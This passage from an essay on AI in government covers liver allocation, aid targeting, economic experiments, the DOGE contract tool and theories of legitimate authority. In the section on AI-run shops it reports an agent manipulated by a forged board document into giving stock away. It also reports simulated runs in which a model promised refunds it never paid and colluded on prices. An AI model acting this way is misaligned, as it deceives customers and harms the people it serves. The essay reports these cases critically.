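
| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
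| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The formula counts only the first five years (1,826 days) of survival, so younger and older patients both come close to the maximum once they have a new liver. The score then depends mostly on how soon a patient would die without one, which is predicted to be sooner for older patients. If the formula counted all the years of survival, a younger patient who would live 25 years with the liver would gain about 22.6 years, an older one who would live 12 would gain about 11.3, and the younger patient would rank higher instead.

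After the scheme began, death rates on the waiting list became equal across the age range, so the score may have corrected an earlier disadvantage for older people. The ranking could be defended if the aim is to save whoever is closest to death, but not if it is to save the most years of life. American and Eurotransplant rules, which rank by severity of disease, did not favour older or younger patients.

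The scheme has also needed human oversight. In September 2019 an untested software change altered which patients appeared on the list and took eight days to remove. During the first wave of Covid-19, hospitals could give a liver to any urgent patient instead of the one the system named. In May 2023 officials stopped part of the calculation from taking into account whether the patient was in hospital. A group of charities asked in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) for independent experts to check the calculation and for it to be shared openly. PSC Support, which represents people with a disease of the bile ducts, says its patients wait longer and that the score doesn't reflect how ill they feel. At the end of 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant was still working on changes that followed a formal review.

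This case partly breaks the expected pattern, because the machine seems to have done well at first even though people dispute the goal and the full results take decades. But its early success was in reducing deaths among people waiting, which everyone wants and doctors can measure within months. The dispute is about years of life that come too late for the formula or the early monitoring to count.

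### A simulated economy and a shared pool

Researchers can test a disputed goal more safely in a game. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built a simulated world in which workers gathered materials, traded and built houses. A learning program was trained to set income tax rates that maximized equality multiplied by productivity. Its rates scored 16% higher on this measure than a tax formula based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez. The simulated workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

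Sætra mentions this work as a sign that techniques for winning games might be useful in politics. But the result depended on the chosen formula, which multiplied equality by productivity. Under that formula, halving one is acceptable if the other doubles, a trade many voters would reject. The workers also couldn't emigrate, strike or vote against the planner.

Real people took part in an experiment by much the same group that had earlier used AI to find a popular rule for sharing wealth. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, asked whether a machine could keep a shared fund alive when players could simply take the money. Each game had four players and a pool of 200 units:

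1. A rule divided some or all of the pool among the players.
2. Each player kept part of their share and returned the rest.
3. The returned amount grew by 40% and went back into the pool, which could never hold more than 200.
4. The game ran for up to 40 rounds, or until the pool was empty.

If each of the four players receives 50 units, returns 36 and keeps 14, the 144 returned units grow to about 202 and refill the pool. A player who keeps all 50 does better that round, but if the others do the same, the pool will be empty.

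The researchers again trained the machine on simulated players, but this time to maximise the total that players took home rather than to win votes. They tested it with 640 new participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each rule.

| Rule for dividing the pool | Games with anyone still active at the end | Games with all four still active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half by past contribution | 30% | 30% |
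| By past contribution only | 60% | 0% |
| Learned by the machine | 65% | About 36% |

Players earned about 150% more under the learned rule than under the best simple rule, which paid by contribution, and the earnings were distributed more equally. The machine cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. Paying by contribution alone shut these players out permanently, because they received nothing and so had nothing to return.

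The machine's advantage in keeping everybody involved was smaller. All four players lasted in about 14 of its 40 games, compared with 12 of 40 under the half-and-half rule. The experiment compared the machine with three fixed formulas, not with a human manager, so it can't show that a machine would manage a fishery better than the people who fish there.

The most useful finding for the efficiency argument came later. The preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem* (2024), describes how the researchers studied the machine's choices and wrote a simple rule that imitated them. With $R$ for the size of the pool and $c_i$ for what player $i$ returned in the last round, that player's share is

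$$w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

When the pool is full, $w$ is 1 and every player gets the same share. At 190 units $w$ is about 0.32, and at 150 it is almost zero, so shares depend almost entirely on what each player returned.

Players earned about as much under this simple rule as under the machine, and their earnings were more equal. Players then earned slightly more in total under a retrained machine, but with more inequality. They thought the simple rule was fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. Koster and colleagues conclude that machine learning could inform policymakers instead of replacing them. A government would need the machine for the research, but could then write the resulting rule into an ordinary law.

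### Finding the people who need help

Togo needed to send emergency cash to poor people in 2020 but had no register showing who they were. The government chose the country's 100 poorest cantons (small districts) for an expanded programme. A model then estimated which mobile phone users there were poorest. Researchers had trained it on surveys to recognise patterns of phone use that tend to go with poverty.

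*Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) compared the phone model with the alternatives. The model wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government was considering, but 9% to 35% more than methods that would need a full register of households. People without phones couldn't qualify. No household register existed, and building one in a pandemic would have taken a long time, so the phone model was probably the better choice that year. A country with time to build a register could reach the opposite conclusion from the same study.

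Choosing districts first may also explain much of the result. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways of giving out aid. One predicts each person's need, which costs money. The other sends aid to the worst-off neighbourhoods, schools or hospitals and leaves further decisions to local staff.

A hypothetical city has 1,000 households in five neighbourhoods of 200. Half of all households need a grant of $1,000, and a grant does nothing for the others. Predicting perfectly which households need one would cost $30,000. A cruder method gives a grant to every household in the poorest neighbourhood, then the next poorest, until the money runs out.

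| Budget | Share of households in need, by neighbourhood | Needy households reached by neighbourhood | Needy households reached by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 90%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 180 | 170 |
| $200,000 | 60%, 55%, 50%, 45%, 40% | 120 | 170 |
| $400,000 | 90%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 320 | 370 |

When the budget is small and neighbourhoods are very unequal, the crude method of choosing by neighbourhood beats even perfect predictions. It wastes 20 grants, but the predictions cost as much as 30. Its advantage shrinks when neighbourhoods are alike, because a person's address is then a poor guide to their need. It also shrinks when the budget is large, because the crude method has to move on to neighbourhoods where fewer people need help, while the cost of prediction stays the same.

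For evenly spaced neighbourhoods, the share of grants that reach someone in need is

$$1-\bar\rho + g\bar\rho\,\frac{M-K}{M-1},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average share of households that don't need help, $M$ is the number of neighbourhoods and $K$ is the number that get grants. The spread between them, $g$, is 0.8 in the unequal city and 0.2 in the other. If local staff can also skip a few households that obviously don't need the money, the crude method does better still.

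The answer depends heavily on what prediction costs. Allegheny County's model uses records the county already has, so its predictions may be cheap, although they are far from perfect. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* also presents a mathematical model, not a trial. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) builds on it by adding limits on data, including limits that protect privacy. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) uses a related model to show that high inequality can make it better to give out aid now than to wait for more accurate predictions.

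A government can also spend its money on seeing more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare this with improving the model. They measure success by the share of the worst-off people whom an office finds. If outcomes and prediction errors both follow a bell curve, that share is

$$V = \frac{\Phi_2\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),\, \Phi^{-1}(\beta);\, \sqrt{R^2}\right)}{\beta}.$$

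Here $\alpha$ is the share of people the office can see, $\beta$ is the share it counts as worst-off, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a cut-off point on the bell curve, and $\Phi_2$ is the chance that a person falls below both cut-offs.

Imagine that 10,000 people lose their jobs, 2,000 of them face the longest unemployment, and the office has enough caseworkers to see 2,000 people.

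| What the office does | How many of the 2,000 it finds |
|---|---|
| Picks people at random | 400 |
| Uses a model with an $R^2$ of 0.25 | About 870 |
| Improves the model to an $R^2$ of 0.45 | About 1,090 |
| Keeps the old model and sees 4,000 people | About 1,380 |

Seeing twice as many people finds about 510 more of those in need, and the better model finds about 215 more. Extra caseworkers are therefore the better investment unless they cost more than about 2.4 times as much as improving the model. An $R^2$ of 0.45 may be unattainable, because social outcomes are hard to predict.

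The researchers checked their conclusions against German records of 553,980 periods of unemployment. Their model had an $R^2$ of only 0.15. An office that used it to pick 10% of jobseekers would find 28% of those who stayed out of work for more than a year, and picking 25% would find 56%. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did almost as well, finding between 1% and 8% fewer, and caseworkers could follow its steps.

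A first model can be very valuable, since even a weak one finds about twice as many people as random selection in the example. After that, adding staff usually helps more than improving accuracy, until the model is nearly perfect. This weakens the case for cutting staff to pay for a better model. But Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues measure only whether an office finds people, and a caseworker with too many clients may do little for them afterwards.

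### Shops run by AI agents

Running a shop ought to suit a machine, because the goal, profit, is agreed and the owner knows within days whether the shop is making money. In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work.

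Anthropic's report *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude lost money running a shop. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also gave discounts to staff who asked for them, though nearly all its customers were staff.

The second phase, which Anthropic described that December, used newer models and gave them better tools for tracking costs and stock. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to making the agent follow procedures, such as checking a supplier's price before promising a price to a customer. A second AI agent that managed the first helped less.

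A version of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom did much worse the same month. Reporters persuaded the agent to give its stock away and buy a PlayStation, and used a forged document to convince it that the board had suspended its AI manager. The business ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

The shops are an exception because an agreed goal and quick feedback weren't enough. Unlike the power stations that dispatch software manages, customers ask for discounts, and companies and citizens would similarly ask a machine in government for special treatment. Later models may resist such requests much better. No human shopkeeper ran the same shop for comparison, and reporters who are trying to ruin a business are harder to deal with than most customers.

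Newer models have made good profits in Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business, but a model can profit through misconduct. In February 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year. In some runs it promised refunds that it never paid and agreed with rivals to keep prices high, but those runs still counted as successes because the bank balance was the only measure in its instructions.

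### Choosing contracts to cancel

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that the Trump administration set up in 2025, used AI for a much more disputed task. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE engineer, wrote a program that used a general-purpose language model to look for unnecessary contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. The program labelled the contracts it selected "munchable".

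ProPublica obtained the program's code and described it in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). The program marked more than 2,000 contracts after giving the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each one. It put the value of roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencing machine used in developing cancer treatments.

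Lavingia accepted that the program had made mistakes and said that people reviewed its choices before the department acted on them. If so, the program only gave advice, and the department is responsible for the cancellations. No experienced contract staff independently judged the same contracts, so we can't tell how the program's performance compares with theirs. The instructions also left the model to decide what the department needed, which is a question about how to treat veterans as well as about money.

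Little is known about what the program saved. In March 2025 the department said it would cancel up to 585 contracts and free about $900 million for other uses, but that figure covered the whole review, not just the program's suggestions. Claims about DOGE's contract savings have generally been unreliable. Politico examined $32.7 billion in claimed savings that summer and could confirm about $1.4 billion. A common mistake was to count the most the government could have spent under a contract as savings. If an agency cancels a contract with a limit of $10 million but had expected to spend only $1 million more, it saves at most $1 million.

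In their opinion essay *AI in Government*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) say that DOGE produced few savings or successful examples of automation. They blame the aims of the people in charge more than the technology, and suggest that AI could have done preliminary reviews of disability claims to reduce a long backlog. They also describe DOGE's plan to use an AI tool to help remove about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Even with perfect software, judging whether that would be efficient requires first deciding what the rules are worth.

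The same problem affects the contracts. If the department cancelled $35,000 of maintenance and a laboratory machine then stood broken for a month, the accounts would show the $35,000 saving but not the delay to research.

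## Whether better results give a right to decide

Suppose ten years of fair trials show that a machine allocates a county's rent aid, hospital places and electricity better than officials do, by standards that the residents accept. The county would then have a good reason to use the machine. Premise 3 of the efficiency argument is the stronger claim that the machine would have authority. A tenant it turned down would then have a duty to accept the decision, and the county would be entitled to enforce it against her will.

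People often confuse how well a system decides with whether it has the right to decide. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) criticizes opponents of automated decisions for often appealing to legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on the subject. A system can be unfair or inaccurate whoever runs it, and even a very accurate one could lack the right to give orders that people have to obey.

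### Rule by those who know best

Epistocracy, or rule by those who know most about politics and policy, is the human version of the same idea. The philosopher David Estlund states an argument for it in order to reject it. Danaher sets the argument out in four steps:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge public decision-making procedures by those outcomes.
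2. In any society, some people are better placed than the rest to know what those outcomes are.
3. If there are such people, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Authority is therefore more likely to be legitimate in the hands of a knowledgeable elite.

The same argument can apply to a machine in place of the elite. The machine doesn't have to be wise about everything, since a group can also know better than others about only a few decisions and for a limited time. A machine might qualify only to match kidney donors with patients, for example.

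Aristotle's answer to step 2, which Estlund discusses in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), was that even the wisest person would decide better with several others, so a small elite is rarely the wisest possible group. But Aristotle made an exception for somebody so much wiser that consulting other people would make the decisions worse. A machine that had won ten years of trials against every mixture of people and software would fit that exception. Estlund adds that the people whose discussion improves a decision don't need a vote on it. The wise could listen to everyone and then decide alone, and a machine could listen to far more people than they could.

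### What makes an expert the boss

Estlund himself objects to step 3 in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), where he calls the move from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He replies to an expert who wants to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

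Most people have never consented to their government either, so its authority must rest on something else. Estlund thinks that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. If someone objects because he wants to dominate another race, his objection carries no weight, because his view is disqualified. But a view can be mistaken and still qualified. Even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably reject that knowledge as a justification for coercing them.

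A kidney exchange is easier to justify by this test than the British liver score. Nearly everyone can accept that the exchange should arrange as many successful transplants as possible, and anyone can count the transplants. With livers, people disagree about whether to save whoever is closest to death or to save the most years of life, and neither view is crazy or vicious. Since such disagreements are likely to continue, a machine that ruled on all of them would fail the test even if its decisions happened to be right.

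A government could try to avoid the problem by choosing rulers by a standard that everybody accepts, such as education. John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people. Estlund grants that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely, but he denies that everyone must accept Mill's conclusion. Educated people may share some other feature, such as the prejudices of their class, that cancels the benefit of their education. People could have a similar suspicion about a machine's training data. Testers can at least give the machine the same case thousands of times while changing details such as an applicant's race, which is hard to do with educated people. But this will find only the biases that somebody thinks to test for.

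Estlund argues that acceptability is not all that matters in government, because people also want decisions to show some intelligence. Otherwise a government could save money by tossing coins, which treats everybody equally. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks a prisoner is innocent still has a duty not to release him, because a jury's procedure tends to reach the right verdict and everyone with a qualified view can see that it does. Within limits, democratic laws likewise bind people even when the laws are mistaken. Even if a more accurate procedure exists, it has no authority if people can reasonably reject it.

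Mulligan objects that this test would defeat democracy too. Someone who has watched voters choose badly for thirty years may think voters shouldn't be in charge, and that view isn't crazy either. Estlund could answer that equal votes place no citizen above another, so they need less justification than a ruling class does. This answer works less well against government by AI, under which all citizens would be equally far below the machine. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, also argues that Estlund's reply doesn't rule out some forms of epistocracy.

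Estlund's theory even offers some support for government by machine. He thinks that a government can have authority over people who never consented to it if it would have been morally wrong of them to refuse. Suppose a machine that dispatches ambulances would save 20 more lives a year than human dispatchers do. A resident who refused to let it take charge only because he dislikes computers would arguably be doing wrong, so the machine might have authority over him anyway. The argument depends on nearly everyone agreeing about what counts as doing better, as they do for ambulances, so it wouldn't work for the county's whole budget.

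### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He models his argument on Estlund's and holds that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results are good.

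Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. People once stocked warehouses by putting books with books and toys with toys. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to any shelf with space. Workers know that the aim is to save space and time, but nobody can find an item without the software's directions. He fears that a series of sensible improvements could make public decisions depend on software in the same way.

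Danaher thinks that taxpayers must be able to examine and challenge the factors a government's software uses to pick out likely tax evaders, because the state can use force against them. They don't have to understand every calculation, but they need to know more than the software's purpose. He gives three reasons why governments will struggle to meet this standard. Companies protect their software as a trade secret, and agencies keep theirs secret so that people can't cheat it. People often can't tell why a system that learns its own rules produced a particular result. And each program works together with many others, so even somebody who understands one of them may not understand the result.

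Opacity is sometimes easy to avoid, though. Simple rules did about as well as the machines in the German unemployment study and the shared-pool experiment. Governments may not always find a simple substitute, but these cases suggest they should look for one before asking citizens to accept a system nobody can understand.

Danaher doesn't recommend getting rid of the systems. Tax evasion would go undetected, and officials have hidden biases of their own that well-designed software might reduce. He considers four ways to keep the systems and preserve people's part in decisions, and finds a weakness in each:

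- **People review the decisions.** They may be unable to understand them. If only experts can, the country has exchanged rule by algorithms for rule by experts.
- **Drugs or implants improve people's reasoning.** Modest improvements wouldn't be enough to follow systems that work with billions of pieces of data.
- **Citizens record officials with their own cameras.** Recordings can show what an official did, but they can't explain how the software reached its answer.
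- **Everyone gets an AI assistant.** Most people would depend on whoever built it. When Danaher wrote, teams of people and computers played the best chess, but being a top player could be a handicap in such a team, because top players second-guessed the computer too often.

He thinks combining human review with better human reasoning is the most promising option, though he isn't very hopeful about it. Since he wrote, AI assistants that will explain almost anything have become common, which makes this option more realistic. But an assistant's explanation of why a tenant was refused can be convincing and still have little to do with how the county's system made the decision.

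Explaining individual decisions may be the wrong aim. A county could tell a tenant that she would have received aid if her debt had been $500 lower. *Beyond transparency* argues that such explanations, and algorithmic transparency in general, create problematic relationships of dependence, although their supporters promise that they empower people. It proposes explanations that help the public scrutinise a system's power and assign responsibility for it. The county would explain why debt counts at all and who decided that it should. A newspaper or an opposition party could take up the question, so tenants wouldn't have to become experts themselves.

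### Whether human standards apply to machines

The philosopher Mikhail Volkov thinks that Danaher oversimplifies. In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a paper from the London School of Economics, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public. When a minister hides her reasons, for example, she may be breaking a duty to the people she governs. Algorithms don't seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that standards made for human rulers don't apply to them with quite the same force. He thinks that critics of rule by algorithms need a different argument, but he doesn't conclude that such rule is legitimate.

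It seems odd to credit a machine for owing nobody an explanation. A tenant whose housing officer refuses to explain a decision can at least complain that he owes her an explanation. If a machine replaces him and nobody owes her one, she has lost a claim she used to have. The people who installed the machine also still have duties, which they can't escape by choosing a tool that has none. Volkov's argument is therefore most troubling when no person controls the machine, because there may then be nobody to blame for the failure to explain.

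### Raz and acting on one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority supports government by AI better than an epistocrat's argument could. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. An authority is legitimate if those people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons themselves.

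In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr (2019) applies this account to government decisions made with AI. He distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A reliable flood forecast has theoretical authority, but an order to leave the valley needs practical authority. Raz tries to explain how anyone could have practical authority.

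Suppose a farmer decides each week whether to take water from a river. She already has a reason not to leave the farms downstream dry, but from her own bank she can't tell how much water they need. She makes the right choice in 70 weeks out of 100. A machine with gauges along the whole river would be right in 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, the weeks divide like this:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
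|---|---|---|
| Farmer right | 63 | 7 |
| Farmer wrong | 27 | 3 |

They disagree in 34 weeks, and the machine is right in 27 of them. If the farmer obeys only when she agrees, she is back to 70 right choices. To benefit from the machine, she has to let its directive replace her own judgement, even when she thinks it is wrong. Raz thinks all legitimate authority works this way.

On this view the farmer doesn't have to vote for the machine, consent to it or understand it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that Raz requires only that people be able to assess an authority's record. This is a serious answer to Danaher, because a farmer can count dry fields without knowing any hydrology.

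The machine must still serve her reasons. If the government had set it to maximise exports, its skill at this would give it no authority over a farmer who had no reason to care about exports. Authority of this kind may also bind some people and not others. Raz thought that an expert on drugs might not be bound by the government's rules on drug safety, since she could do better by her own judgement. An engineer who understood the river well enough to do better than the machine would likewise be free to ignore it. Governments usually claim authority over everyone and across most subjects, and a machine would seldom have that much authority by Raz's test.

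People may also be unable to tell whether the machine passes. Rost argues that if it were far more capable than they are, they might lose the ability to judge its record. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, raises a related problem that applies to ordinary experts. He thinks that an expert's authority has to make up for people's own unreliability, so it is justified only if obeying doesn't expose them to very similar problems. The farmer may be as bad at choosing a machine as she is at judging the river. If a good machine is right in 90 weeks and a bad one in 50, and $q$ is her chance of picking a good one, she can expect

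$$90q + 50(1 - q) = 50 + 40q$$

right choices. That is more than her own 70 only if $q$ is above a half.

Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. *The Service Conception* calls this the "independence condition". Choosing a spouse is a natural example. Even if a machine's matches led to fewer divorces, most people would think it had no right to order anyone to marry.

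It is less clear whether the exception covers politics. A woman who chooses her husband makes the decision herself, but a voter in a town of 10,000 has one vote and often loses. Raz himself justified democracy mainly by the good government it tends to produce. A pluralist could say that a town also ought to make some decisions for itself, such as whom to commemorate in the main square. But that argument would rest on the value of deciding together, which Raz's condition doesn't explain.

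That gap underlies a leading objection to his whole account. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's test doesn't capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. Suppose a county treasurer loses an election but refuses to leave and keeps issuing excellent budgets. Residents might well act better on their own reasons by following her than by following the winner, so Raz's test would seem to give her authority. But most people would say she lost her authority when she lost the election.

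Raz could reply that ignoring elections does great harm in the long run, so residents have strong reasons not to obey her. That is probably true, but it makes ignoring elections wrong only because of the later harm. Many people would still object if she did no harm, and they could make the same objection to an excellent machine that somebody connected to the treasury overnight.

### Whether equality rules out a machine

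Lechterman asks whether the usual defences of democracy would still hold if a machine could govern very well. He imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything in digital form, including the critics of biased algorithms. It knows what citizens want but follows its own judgement about justice and the common good. Instrumentalists often defend democracy because democracies tend to be more peaceful and prosperous and to respect human rights. If the algocrat did better on all of these, Lechterman says, a consistent instrumentalist would have to accept a moral obligation to hand over power to it.

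Instrumentalists can object that today's systems are biased and can be hacked, but these are reasons to wait only until engineers solve the problems. A better reply is that the results of a political system include its effects on the people who take part in it. Mill thought that having a vote improved citizens by giving them public responsibilities. If people under the algocrat became passive and ignorant, that would count against its rule. But the algocrat could detect this too, and might organise debates to keep them active and informed.

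Others defend democracy on grounds of equality. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), argues that people have a complaint when they are subordinate to another person. Democracy helps answer that complaint by giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. A dictator's kindness doesn't answer it, because he would still be everyone's superior.

Lechterman doubts that such arguments rule out the algocrat, because it isn't a person, doesn't live among its subjects and demands no privileges. People who have to ration water in a drought don't feel that the weather is their social superior, and people under the algocrat would at least all be equally powerless.

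Real machines, however, have owners and engineers. If ten people in a country of ten million can change the machine's objective function, those ten have far more influence than anybody else, and Kolodny's complaint applies to them. Danaher makes a similar point about the elites who design algorithms. So equality is a good argument against any machine a government could install today, though not against an algocrat that nobody controlled.

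Another egalitarian argument might work even then. Rost draws on Christiano's view that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. A machine might weigh everyone's interests equally, but by a method that nobody could check. A citizen whose village lost its hospital could not tell whether her interests had counted as much as her neighbours'.

### The pets of kind owners

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to a machine ruler on grounds of freedom. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if people are lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Many researchers worry about whether such computers would be kind. Sparrow thinks kindness would not solve the main problem, because people ruled by a kind computer would still be in the position of pets.

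He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Laws can be compatible with freedom only if citizens can contest them and, in the end, remove the government that makes them.

Sparrow argues that a friendly machine that interfered only when this was in people's interests would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. He agrees that consulting people and carrying out their wishes is a good use for AI as a tool. But if a machine promised to do this and was intelligent enough to defeat any attempt to limit it, people would still depend on its goodwill. Even a guarantee that it would never want to harm them wouldn't satisfy him, because it could harm them if it did want to. He doubts that engineers could make such a wish impossible for a superintelligence, and he warns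 that a machine with fixed motives might also have a fixed and mistaken idea of people's interests.

Pettit suggests an "eyeball test", which holds that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People ruled by a machine would have reason to try to please it, because they would depend on it for what they need.

This argument answers Lechterman more directly than the argument from equality does, since it applies whether or not the master is a person. Its weakness is that it counts too much as domination. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that a large enough group of fellow citizens could always combine to override anyone's protections, so on Pettit's account nobody has ever been free. Defenders can reply that millions of people find it hard to combine, while a single machine could override those protections without persuading anybody. Rost lists domination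 by a permanently superior machine among the problems that better institutions alone can't solve and that need new political theory.

Sparrow's argument is about superintelligence and doesn't apply to every smaller system. Allegheny County can ignore its rent aid model, so the model doesn't dominate anyone, although the officials who use it might. The objection gets stronger as it becomes harder for people to contest a machine's decisions or take back the power they gave it.

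### Living under laws one had no part in

Some philosophers think that democracy is valuable because it is a form of self-rule. People who had no part in making their laws might feel alienated from their society, even if the laws are excellent. As Lechterman describes this view, having a voice lets people see their social world as something they made. A machine could build a neighbourhood a better playground than the residents would have built, but the residents wouldn't have planned it, argued over it and paid for it themselves.

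Unlike most objections, this one doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes or having an owner. It is also stronger for small decisions than for large ones. A resident can change a playground by turning up to a meeting, but in a country of ten million her vote will almost certainly never decide an election, and she may dislike most of the laws that result. She can still join a party, persuade a neighbour or march, so her part in politics is larger than her share of the votes. It is hard to say how much of the world she sees as her own making.

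Lechterman thinks that the weight of this interest is unclear and that many people might trade it for a large reduction in injustice. This trade seems reasonable when lives are at stake. Few callers waiting for an ambulance would feel alienated because no citizen helped choose it. Living one's whole life under other people's good decisions is different, and someone could accept the machine in the ambulance service while wanting her town to keep choosing its own schools and parks.

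### Why approval in a poll is not authorisation

Even if enough people wanted a machine ruler, these objections would still matter, because people can see a ruler as legitimate when it isn't. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points to the biblical instruction to give Caesar what is Caesar's. The instruction assumes that Caesar isn't a robber, and being popular wouldn't stop him from being one.

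In a 2021 IE University survey, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Lechterman reports that 40% of Americans agreed. The IE survey is now mainly of historical interest because it came out more than a year before ChatGPT, when most respondents had never used a system that could hold a long conversation about policy. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey about particular uses of AI, Americans were much more willing to let it search for fraud in benefit claims than to let it help decide how to govern the country.

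Perceived legitimacy also depends on how much the AI decides. The communication researchers Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an online experiment with 572 people, published in 2020, about decisions in the European Union. Participants saw politicians working with AI as no less legitimate than politicians alone, both in how they reached decisions and in the results, but tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. A survey that asks only whether people want "more AI in government" would not measure this difference.

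Even a large majority in a poll doesn't authorise anything. Suppose 17 people out of 100 would replace the mayor with AI, another 17 the transport minister and another 17 the health minister. A pollster could truthfully report that 51% want to replace some politicians, although only 17 support each change. The respondents also haven't said which AI they want, what powers it should have or who may change its goals. They weren't deciding for the country, and people the pollster didn't call had no chance to argue with them or vote against them.

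An election or a referendum can deal with most of this. Everyone entitled to vote knows the question and the date, opponents can campaign, and the law sets out beforehand what will follow from the result. Chatbots have already run for office. Lechterman cites one called Alisa, which challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, but knows of none that has won. If one did win under fair rules, its authority would come from the vote, and a rival with better forecasts would have no claim to replace it. It would still matter whether citizens could later withdraw that authority, and Sparrow would say that if they could not, they had only chosen their owner.

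Parliaments can authorise a machine too, usually for a narrower task, as Norway's did for the Housing Bank. The software could calculate an allowance just as accurately before the vote, but the agency needed the vote to have a proper legal basis for letting the software decide.

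## Who answers for a machine's decision

Norway's parliament can authorise software to decide who gets housing allowance, but it can't hold the software accountable for a mistake. A tenant wrongly refused the allowance will want to know what happened, who will correct it and whether anybody will face consequences. Officials often fail to give those answers, so the question is whether answers become even harder to get when a machine decides.

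### What accountability requires

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor can be an official or a whole agency. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Their dealings have three stages:

1. The actor has a duty to tell the forum what it did and to justify it.
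2. The forum can question the actor.
3. The forum judges the conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

The consequences can be informal. A minister may have to resign, or may only face an unpleasant television interview. An ombudsman usually can't force an agency to do anything, but parliament can act on the ombudsman's findings. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates accountability from merely giving out information. A government that publishes its software's code is therefore transparent, but it isn't accountable until a particular body examines the code and can bring consequences for someone. Consulting the public beforehand doesn't count either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

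A machine can do some of this. It can keep a fuller record than a clerk, and a language model can answer questions at any hour. A court can rule that the machine's decision was wrong. But software can't be fired, so it lacks one reason an official has to take care beforehand. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, which may prevent the next mistake but penalises no one. For consequences to matter, they have to fall on a person or an organisation. A person held responsible must then explain a decision she didn't make and, if the system is as opaque as Danaher fears, may not understand.

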